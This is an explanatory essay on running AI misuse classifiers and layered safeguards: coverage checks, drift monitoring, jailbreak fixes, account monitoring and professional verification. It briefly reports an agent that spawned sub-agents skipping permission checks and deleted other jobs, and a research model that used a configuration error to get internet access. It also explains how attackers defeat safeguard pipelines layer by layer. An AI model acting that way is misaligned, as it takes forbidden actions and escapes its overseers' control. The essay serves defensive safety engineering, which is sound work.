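Anthropic already had two sensible checks in February. It periodically listed its deployed models across products and platforms, and it sent identical test prompts to its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's clouds to confirm that all three blocked the same content. Neither check found the gap, presumably because nobody had realized that the classifiers needed to run on the feedback platforms too.

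A better inventory starts with the computers that run the model, because a list of products can leave out whatever its author has forgotten. The company counts every request that reaches a model and compares the total with the classifier's own count:

unexplained requests = requests answered − requests scored − requests with an approved exemption

This count should be zero. The contractors' traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so the count would have revealed the gap on the first day.

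As a second check, the company regularly sends each route a test message that the classifier must block. The test account needs the same settings as the route's real users, since a test from an ordinary customer's account would have passed throughout the eleven months. The company should also check the classifier's own verdict, because the model may refuse the message by itself and hide the classifier's failure, and confirm that the block appears in the log.

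The classifier should still score and log exchanges from approved users who are exempt from blocking. An absence of flags then becomes a warning that the classifier may not be running. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's production system in its December 2025 trial, the contractors' traffic would have produced about 200 flags a day. Even if the true rate had been a hundred times lower, the chance of a week with no flags would have been e^(−14), or about one in a million.

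A small random sample of raw traffic would also have been enough. A security commentator's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic monitors between 0.02% and all of its internal traffic after the fact, depending on the kind of use. A 0.2% sample of the contractors' traffic would have contained 800 exchanges a day, and a reviewer would soon have noticed that none of them had a score. Sampling is much worse at finding a single incident. If someone misuses the model in 20 exchanges, a 0.2% sample misses all of them 96% of the time.

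The surrounding software also has to handle cases where the classifier returns no verdict. Anthropic wrote in February that an outage in which the system answers harmful questions instead of returning an error would be worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak is available. That seems right, since an attacker needs no skill to benefit from an outage. A sole gatekeeper should therefore block by default, even though the whole service then goes down whenever the classifier crashes.

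A classifier can also return no verdict while it is running. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested reasoning models as safety judges with a limit on output tokens. If a model reached the limit while still reasoning, it returned an empty reply, which software can wrongly treat as a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts.

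Harmful prompts may be the most likely to trigger this failure. For o3, half of the simple harmless prompts got a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with added attack text needed a limit of 117 for half to get one. The harmful prompts were also longer, so Leong can't say whether the harmful content itself raised the limit needed. A limit that works on everyday questions could still fail on attacks, so the test messages should include some long and complicated ones.

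Exemptions also need an owner and an expiry date. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Following old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks. People found out only when one of those agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. If every exemption lapsed after 90 days unless someone renewed it, a forgotten exemption would lead to complaints from its users rather than a lasting gap in coverage.

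### Noticing that the traffic has changed

A classifier that runs on every exchange can still become less accurate as its traffic changes, such as when a company launches in a new country or sells to a new profession, or when users pick up new slang. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the system reports no error because nobody has labelled the new traffic.

The scores themselves can give an early warning. Leong's monitor stores a set of scores from normal traffic and compares them with the most recent 100 or 200, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

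D = the largest value, over all scores x, of |F_recent(x) − F_normal(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of normal scores are at or below 0.1 but only 70% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. To choose the alarm threshold for D, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of unchanged traffic, recorded the highest D in each, and picked a value near the top of those.

The main experiment had 800 runs across four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched abruptly to 300 altered ones, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised a correct alarm and no alarm on a matching stream without a change. It never missed a change completely, so the other 13.2% all involved false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

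The delay depended on both the classifier and the change, as this table of average delays in prompts shows.

| Classifier | Paraphrased requests | Singlish | Published jailbreaks | Machine-optimised attack text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (small, fine-tuned) | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation (small, fine-tuned) | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

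A builder who replaces one classifier with another should therefore recalibrate the monitor too.

These results are much better than a company should expect in practice, because real traffic doesn't switch to mostly harmful prompts overnight. When Leong simulated a steady trickle of altered prompts, the monitor detected the change 80% of the time only once they made up 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share after about 930 prompts. In the imaginary service used earlier to illustrate thresholds, one exchange in a million is harmful, so even 4% is 40,000 times the harmful share. A company can use drift detection to notice that its users have changed, but not to notice the arrival of a few attackers.

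The monitor also rarely detects attacks that fool the classifier, since those attacks get the same low scores as harmless text. Leong collected 22 attacks that had made DeBERTa score harmful prompts as safe, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier helps somewhat. In a related test, Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled DeBERTa.

Ordinary variety in traffic also causes false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. A company should calibrate its monitor on its own mix of traffic, and preferably run a separate monitor for each access route and major language.

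The flag rate is the simplest thing to watch. The imaginary service blocks about 5,000 exchanges a day, and if the blocks were independent, random variation would rarely move that number by more than about 200. Real blocks cluster, so the company has to learn the normal range from its own past counts. A sudden fall deserves as much attention as a rise, since it may mean part of the traffic no longer reaches the classifier.

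After an alarm, people need to label a random sample of the new traffic. Leong also tried an automatic correction that reweights old labelled examples to resemble the new traffic, but for three of the four classifiers it stopped working without any visible error. Simplifying the data beforehand fixed this for two of them on the one type of change tested. A sole gatekeeper shouldn't depend on this correction yet. If the labels show that accuracy hasn't dropped and only the mix of subjects has changed, a new threshold may be enough. Otherwise the classifier needs new training data.

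### Fixing a jailbreak

Anthropic learns about jailbreaks from its bug bounty, outside testers and firms that search the dark web for jailbreaks on sale. In February its bounty paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month were taking part. thezvi concluded from the August report that UK AISI is much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks.

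Anthropic's response to a jailbreak depends on whether the jailbreak is widely known, how universal it is, how much of the model's ability it preserves, how much work each fix would take, and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users. Retraining is the lasting fix. If the company needs something faster in the meantime, it can lower the classifier's threshold for the affected subject, send requests on that subject to a weaker model, suspend the accounts involved, or withdraw the model.

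Speed matters as much as robustness here. If one public jailbreak is fixed before the next appears, the share of days on which attackers have one is

exposure = jailbreaks per year × days to fix each one / 365

Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Staying within one day in ten allows 2.6 such jailbreaks a year if each fix takes 14 days, or 18 if each takes two days.

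By February, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025, which was better than it had predicted. But it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones its testers found privately, and it was still working on the most recent.

One day in ten also seems a loose target for a sole gatekeeper. Anthropic argues that a weapons project takes months, so an attacker who loses access after a day gains little. That is reasonable for a novice who needs guidance at every step, but less convincing for someone who can prepare a list of questions and wait for the next jailbreak.

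Retraining on a jailbreak can teach the classifier to block the jailbreak's format, so the new training data should include harmless requests in that format. The team then has to reset the threshold, because retraining also changes the scores of ordinary text.

Before release, developers should test the new version on the reported attack, fresh variations on it, every earlier jailbreak, and harmless text in each language and subject that matters. A version that blocks the new attack but lets through five of 300 old ones that its predecessor stopped could easily be a step backwards, since attackers already know the old ones. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty before it deploys a significant change, which is a good way to find weaknesses that no stored test covers.

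The team should keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails, and repeat the coverage checks after the switch. It should also search stored traffic for earlier uses of the jailbreak, which is possible only if the logs exist. The transcripts of the contractors' traffic survived, but any search had to begin by classifying them all from scratch.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Companies don't always choose how to respond to a failure. The export controls that kept Fable 5 off the market until July 1, 2026, followed a report of a jailbreak.

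The government and Anthropic gave different but compatible accounts. The government worried that jailbreaks would defeat the models' guardrails. Anthropic said its access controls couldn't check users' nationality, so it could comply only by suspending both models for everyone.

The government was reasonably worried that a jailbreak of a model this good at hacking could do serious damage before anyone fixed it. But a jailbreak alone is a poor reason to withdraw a model. Testers with enough time have found jailbreaks for every generation of Anthropic's classifiers, so withdrawing a model over any jailbreak would keep every such model off the market. A regulator also needs to know whether the jailbreak is universal, how much of the model's ability survives it, whether it works from an ordinary account, and how soon the company can fix it. A company that can answer these questions within hours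 has a better chance of keeping its model available.

The government let selected companies and agencies use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, before the public got Fable 5 back. It was evidently relying on who those users were rather than on what a classifier would block. A company that can already restrict a model to verified users could offer to do that instead of shutting the model down completely.

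### The release pause of November 2026

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company kept its Mythos-class model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would not release any new frontier model to the general public until its misuse classifiers had improved.

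Earlier that month, Anthropic had judged its safeguards good enough to release Fable 5.2. The pause applies only to new models, so it doesn't reduce the risk from Fable 5.2. The two decisions may be consistent, since a more capable model needs a better classifier, but the pause suggests that Anthropic sees little safety margin in its current classifiers. The results of its automated red-teaming, announced in October, may have contributed.

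Amodei wants laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit the pace of development, and he presents the company's voluntary steps as a first move towards them. He argues that companies copy responsible practices once these help a competitor attract staff and customers. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

The same announcement also included a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), outside forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate doesn't apply to the release pause, which affects what the public can misuse, not how fast the technology advances. The release pause has a different weakness, which the security commentator had raised in August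 about the restrictions on Mythos 5. The commentator believed that equally capable models, such as GLM 5.3, were already freely available. If so, holding back one company's model protects people less, though it still avoids adding another capable model to those the public can use.

A pause is the only response to a weak classifier that doesn't depend on the classifier working, but its value depends on the conditions for ending it. Anthropic could commit to a maximum rate of serious vulnerabilities at a stated flag rate, a maximum time to fix a jailbreak, and a count of unexplained requests that stays at zero. One reason to want this in writing is that Anthropic recently narrowed its risk threshold for novel weapons, according to The Next Web, from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. thezvi expects AI companies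 to find a way around any threshold a model crosses if crossing it seems harmless to them. Without a published standard, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic went ahead with its next release because the classifiers had improved or because it had decided to accept more risk.

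## Combining the classifier with explicit rules and other safeguards

A company that doubts its classifier can use it for fewer decisions. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biology and drug research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and did not use automated monitors to block answers in real time. It mainly relied on limiting access to approved organisations. Fable 5 is nearly the opposite case, since the general public can use it and a classifier determines which biology answers they get.

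Most products need both kinds of safeguard, so the builder has to work out which decisions to give to each.

### Which decisions suit a rule

A rule works well when a program can look up the answer, such as whether an account belongs to a vetted laboratory, and badly when someone has to interpret text. Two people can test a proposed rule by separately applying it to the same 50 cases. If they disagree about several cases, the rule contains a judgement that a classifier or a person should make. "Only approved accounts may use the virology tools" would pass this test, but "no conversations about acquiring restricted chemicals" would fail.

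| Decision | Who should make it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| May this account use the model for virology? | A rule, once a person has vetted the applicant | Stolen logins and dishonest applicants |
| May this agent delete files or place orders? | A rule set by the user or employer | A permitted action can still do harm |
| Does this file match a known dangerous sequence? | A rule | Altered and new sequences |
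| Would this answer help someone make a weapon? | A classifier | Jailbreaks and blind spots |
| Should this customer lose access? | A person who has read the flagged exchanges | Slowness |

Rules are especially useful for agents, whose harmful actions may contain no harmful text. If an agent has no permission to send money, a prompt that fools both the model and the classifier still won't give it that permission. But an agent with permission to send email can still send a confidential file to the wrong person. OpenAI's dots, agents that work continuously on a user's behalf, have both kinds of protection. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts.

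A list of known files or genetic sequences is also easy to check, but an exact match fails if someone changes a single letter. A program can instead measure how similar a sequence is to each one on the list. Someone then has to choose a cutoff, as with a classifier's threshold, but outsiders who have the list can still check the decision.

Keyword lists are a poor basis for blocking, as the question about sarin's formula showed. They work better for choosing which exchanges to send to a stronger classifier, because a harmless match then uses some extra computing instead of causing a wrong block.

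### One biology request in a combined system

Suppose a virologist with an ordinary account uploads a virus's genetic sequence and asks an AI agent to plan experiments on how the virus infects cells. The table shows how this request would move through an imaginary system that adds a file check, tool permissions and account monitoring to a fallback like Anthropic's.

| Layer | Result | What the log records | What the user sees |
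|---|---|---|---|
| Account rule | No biology verification, so the standard policy applies | Account type, version of the rule | Nothing |
| File rule | No match with the restricted list | The file's fingerprint and the result | Nothing |
| The model's training | The model starts to answer, because the request looks like ordinary research | The text so far | The first words of an answer |
| Classifier | The score crosses the threshold and the answer stops | Score, threshold, version of the classifier | A notice that a less capable model will answer because the subject is restricted biology, with a link to apply for verification |
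| Fallback model | The weaker model answers | Which model wrote the text | The answer, labelled with the model's name |
| Tool rule | The agent has no permission to order materials | Any attempted order | A message only if the agent tries |
| Account monitor | One block is too little to act on | The block, in the account's history | Nothing |

The classifier makes the decision here, but its content policy alone is not enough to help this user well, because dangerous biology can look just like ordinary research.

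If the virologist had a verified account, the account rule would select a more permissive biology policy, and the classifier wouldn't have to infer from the text who was asking. It would score the exchange under that policy, and the full answer would probably get through. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, works roughly like this.

The log should contain every layer's verdict, even when an earlier layer has already blocked the output. Otherwise nobody can calculate how often two layers miss the same attack.

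Deciding how much to tell the user is harder. Researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker can defeat a pipeline of safeguards one layer at a time, and one remedy is not to reveal which layer blocked a request. The notice in the table therefore names the subject but not the layer. An attacker can still partly work out the layer, because a refusal in the model's own words looks different from a fallback notice, and an answer that stops halfway was not stopped by the file check. A company could make all the messages identical, but honest users would then find them less helpful.

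There is less reason to hide rules that check facts. Telling people that virology questions require a verified account doesn't help them get around the requirement, because rewording a question doesn't verify the account.

### When the rule and the classifier disagree

If a rule prohibits an action, the system should block it even when the classifier gives it a low score. A low score for a command to delete a folder means that the command looks harmless, not that the agent has permission to delete the folder.

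If a rule permits something and the classifier flags it, the system should usually follow the classifier, because most permissions are general. An account's permission to use a model reveals very little about a particular request. The exception is a permission written to override the classifier on one subject, such as virology for a vetted vaccine laboratory, and that permission should not extend to hacking. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which kept the cybersecurity safeguards trained into GPT-5.5, and said it would investigate activity that didn't fit a customer's approved research.

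These principles give a simple order of decisions:

1. If a prohibition applies, block the request.
2. If an exemption covers both the account and the subject, use the exemption's threshold. Otherwise use the standard one.
3. If the score is above that threshold, block the exchange or fall back to a weaker model.
4. Otherwise deliver the answer and log the scores.

The second step assumes that even exempt accounts have some threshold. OpenAI decided in June that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 didn't need one, and there is a reasonable case for that: biologists' ordinary work would trigger constant blocks, the customers are few and identifiable, and the model still refuses openly malicious requests. But without a threshold, a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login can get everything the laboratory can. A very high threshold, which stops only requests that no legitimate researcher would make,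 would cause few wrong blocks and seems worth having.

Disagreements between the rules and the classifier are also good cases for human review. If reviewers keep finding that a rule blocks harmless requests, the company should rewrite the rule rather than let the classifier override it. An override would be quicker, but it would make the decision depend on the classifier again, which the rule was meant to prevent.

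The company's written policy for users is separate from the classifier and the explicit rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) sets out prohibitions that apply to every user and discusses its real-time blocks separately. A prohibited use remains prohibited even if the classifier misses it, so a user can't argue that receiving the answer implied permission. A block is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since most blocks are false positives.

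### When a second layer helps

A second layer is useful only if it catches attacks that the first one misses:

share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose that each of two layers misses 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second misses 5% of what got past the first, and together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If their errors are correlated, so that the second misses 60% of what got past the first, together they miss 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. Out of 10,000 attacks, 300 succeed instead of 25, even though each layer alone still misses 5%.

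A less accurate safeguard can therefore be the better one to add. If a third safeguard misses 30% of attacks on its own but its errors are independent of the first's, the two together miss only 1.5%, compared with 3% for the first combined with the more accurate but similar safeguard.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similar their classifiers' judgements were using the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two classifiers rank the same jailbreak attempts by score. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The linear probe, which reads the protected model's activations, correlated less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers of different sizes did with each other. All three learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from what they read.

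Combining the two separate classifiers improved protection only modestly. Combining the larger one with the probe, a less correlated pair, stopped many more attacks and used less compute. Every combination blocked the same share of WildChat, so the comparison is fair.

The correlation covers all the scores, but a builder mainly cares about the attacks that get missed. Two classifiers could rank most attacks differently and still both fail on the most dangerous ones. The attacks also came from a stored collection, so nobody was adapting them to the combined system. An attacker who knows about both layers will look for something that gets past both, which makes the layers' errors more alike.

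An earlier Anthropic experiment gives a rough idea of how often different safeguards miss the same attacks. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, adding an output classifier cut the success rate of attacks from 2% to 0.5%, so it missed about a quarter of those that had got past refusal training and the input classifier. That is a useful improvement, but someone told that a classifier catches 95% of attacks would expect it to miss far fewer.

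To measure the overlap, a tester runs every layer on every attack and looks at the attacks that got past the first layer. This requires a large sample of attacks. If the first layer misses 50 of 1,000 attacks and the second misses 30 of those 50, the estimated overlap is 60%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 45% to 74%. Testers should also know about both layers when they write the attacks, because attacks aimed only at the first will make the second look more independent than it is.

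The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) recommends testing safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests show which component is weak, while combined tests can reveal problems between components that each work correctly alone, such as a file check that reads an attachment before another program unpacks it.

Safeguards of very different kinds are more likely to fail for different reasons. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The rule restricting network access contained a mistake, but the monitors didn't depend on that rule. A product that combines permissions with a classifier benefits in the same way, although OpenAI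 was containing its own model rather than filtering answers for users.

### Training the model on a published specification

Every major product already has a layer of protection in the protected model's own training. Some companies publish a specification of how they want the model to behave and train it accordingly. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its specification, the Model Spec, around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, within firm boundaries that the company sets. OpenAI argued that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

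A model that understands why a request is dangerous may refuse versions of it that the rules don't cover. But values are harder to audit than specific instructions. A tester can easily check whether a model refuses to write ransomware, but two testers may disagree about whether an answer minimised harm.

Tests by Sharma and colleagues showed that refusals add little protection against the attacks a classifier most needs help with. Wording that gets a harmful request past the model may also get it past the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training is more useful for making the model resist instructions to disguise its answers. The classifier would then have plainer text to judge.

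### Monitoring accounts

A monitor that follows an account over time can detect things that no single exchange reveals, such as a project split across many conversations or repeated attempts at a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of ordinary exchanges and a user sends 1,000 of them. The expected number of flags is 0.5, and if flags were independent, only about one such account in 5,800 would collect five or more. An attacker who tries hundreds of variations on a jailbreak would quickly pass five flags unless nearly all of the variations evaded the classifier.

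Flags on the same account are not independent. A biologist whose messages the classifier blocks 5% of the time would collect about 50 flags in 1,000 messages, so the monitor has to compare the account with others in the same field, or somebody has to read what the classifier flagged. Consequences should also increase gradually. Anthropic's policy allows the company to warn a user, slow down or limit the account, and suspend or terminate access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) treats getting around a safeguard as a reason in itself to remove access. This helps because reviewers can often recognise an attempt to defeat the classifier more easily than they can establish what the user wanted to do with the answer.

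*Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes OpenAI's safeguards for its ChatGPT agent. Automated systems and human experts watch for violations, and the company can suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact law enforcement. NTI calls this commendable but asks how well the system will withstand jailbreaks. Account monitoring can't fully protect against them because it usually acts after the user has received an answer. It is most useful against harms that require many answers over a long period.

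Attackers can also spread their work over several accounts or hide among other people's traffic. If 10,000 people use a model through one intermediary, the model's developer may see a single customer with mixed interests. From November 20, 2026, OpenAI requires approval for services that give others direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*. Apps that only build a model into their own features are exempt, so many users will still reach the models through someone else's account.

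The main drawback of account monitoring for honest users is the loss of privacy, because it requires keeping or analysing their conversations. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing in August 2026 to detect misuse while protecting sensitive conversations from exposure. Without a system like this, a company that promises business customers not to store their data has to give up most monitoring of their accounts.

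### Verifying professionals

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that buying a subscription does not give anyone access to the model. Before approving a customer, OpenAI reviews the applicant's mission, proposed use, research oversight and ability to control access, and verifies that the business is genuine. Approved customers must limit access to employees who need it and remove people who no longer do. OpenAI can ask for more information, narrow what the customer may do, or revoke access.

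A review like this can consider evidence that never appears in a prompt, such as whether the company exists and has a biosafety committee. It can also take days, while a classifier has to decide as the answer streams. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 30, 2026) again includes trust-based access among the safeguards.

Small and new institutions have the most trouble meeting such requirements. OpenAI began offering eligible academic laboratories access to GPT-Rosalind in October 2026, as its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced, but its help page limits applications to US universities. A qualified researcher in Nairobi or an independent scientist would still need another way to get access.

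Credentials are also weak evidence of good intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. Finding that a use could support weapons development is much weaker than finding an actual weapons programme, but a check of professional status alone might well have admitted some of these users, so verified accounts still need monitoring.

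Gounder, a physician, also points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that the cases revealed gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research. DNA screening is a useful extra layer because a different company does it. A firm that makes DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and a jailbreak that fools an AI model's classifier doesn't affect that comparison.

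### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous things. This matters most for downloadable models, because the developer can't force other people to run its classifier. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it later published. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

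The Frontier Model Forum explains why removing dangerous knowledge from a model has limits. Models can piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material. For example, a model that is excellent at programming has presumably learned much of what hacking requires. Removing everything relevant would also make the model much less useful for legitimate work, since biology that can be misused also supports vaccine design. A user can put the missing knowledge back by including it in a prompt or by training the model further. Methods that try to erase knowledge after training may be easy to reverse with a small dataset.

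Choosing what to add to a model's training seems to have some effect too. OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 extra biology training but did not specifically train it on virology or the creation of biological threats. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on a test of laboratory work (63.2% versus 55.8%) but did worse on troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI still treated its overall biological and chemical capability as high enough to need strong safeguards.

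Removing weapons knowledge from a model complements a classifier well, despite the small effect on Kimi's score. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model lacks, so the two layers should fail for fairly different reasons. Removal can also make fallback safer, because the company can send flagged requests to a capable model that knows less about weapons.

### The costs of more layers

Each new layer can add false positives. If two classifiers each wrongly block 0.05% of traffic and rarely block the same exchange, together they wrongly block almost 0.1%. In a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that is nearly 10,000 wrong blocks instead of 5,000. A company that wants to keep the total at 0.05% has to raise both thresholds, and each classifier then misses more attacks. Cunningham's team avoided part of this problem by averaging two scores into one decision, but this doesn't work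 for permissions because they have no score to average.

More layers also mean more settings to get wrong, as the contractors' eleven months without biology classifiers showed. The company also has to decide what happens when each layer fails. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, also stops the output of OpenAI's most capable research models if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. That is a safe default, but a product with seven such layers would go down whenever any one of them failed.

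Combining safeguards may also lead each team to relax because the others exist. Suppose two teams each let their layer's miss rate rise from 5% to 10% to reduce user complaints, and the second layer still misses 60% of what gets past the first. The combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%, which is worse than the 5% that either layer alone would have missed before the change.

Combining safeguards can also leave no one responsible for a failure. After a harmful answer gets out, the team that trains the model can say that the classifier was there to stop jailbreaks. The classifier team can say that the account should have lost access after its twentieth block, and the monitoring team can say that nobody told it about a change in the threshold. All three may be right, but if none of them has to fix the problem, the next attack will succeed too.

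The company should therefore make one person or group responsible for the combined miss rate for each serious harm, with the authority to delay a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which approved the whole safeguards plan for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, is close to this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes OpenAI's approach as defence in depth. EconoTimes reports that models and their safeguards have to pass a safety review before each new stage of use.

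The company should regularly switch off one safeguard at a time in a test environment and count the attacks that the others catch. If nearly every serious attack gets through when the classifier is off, the company should set the classifier's threshold and plan its response to failures as though there were no other safeguards.
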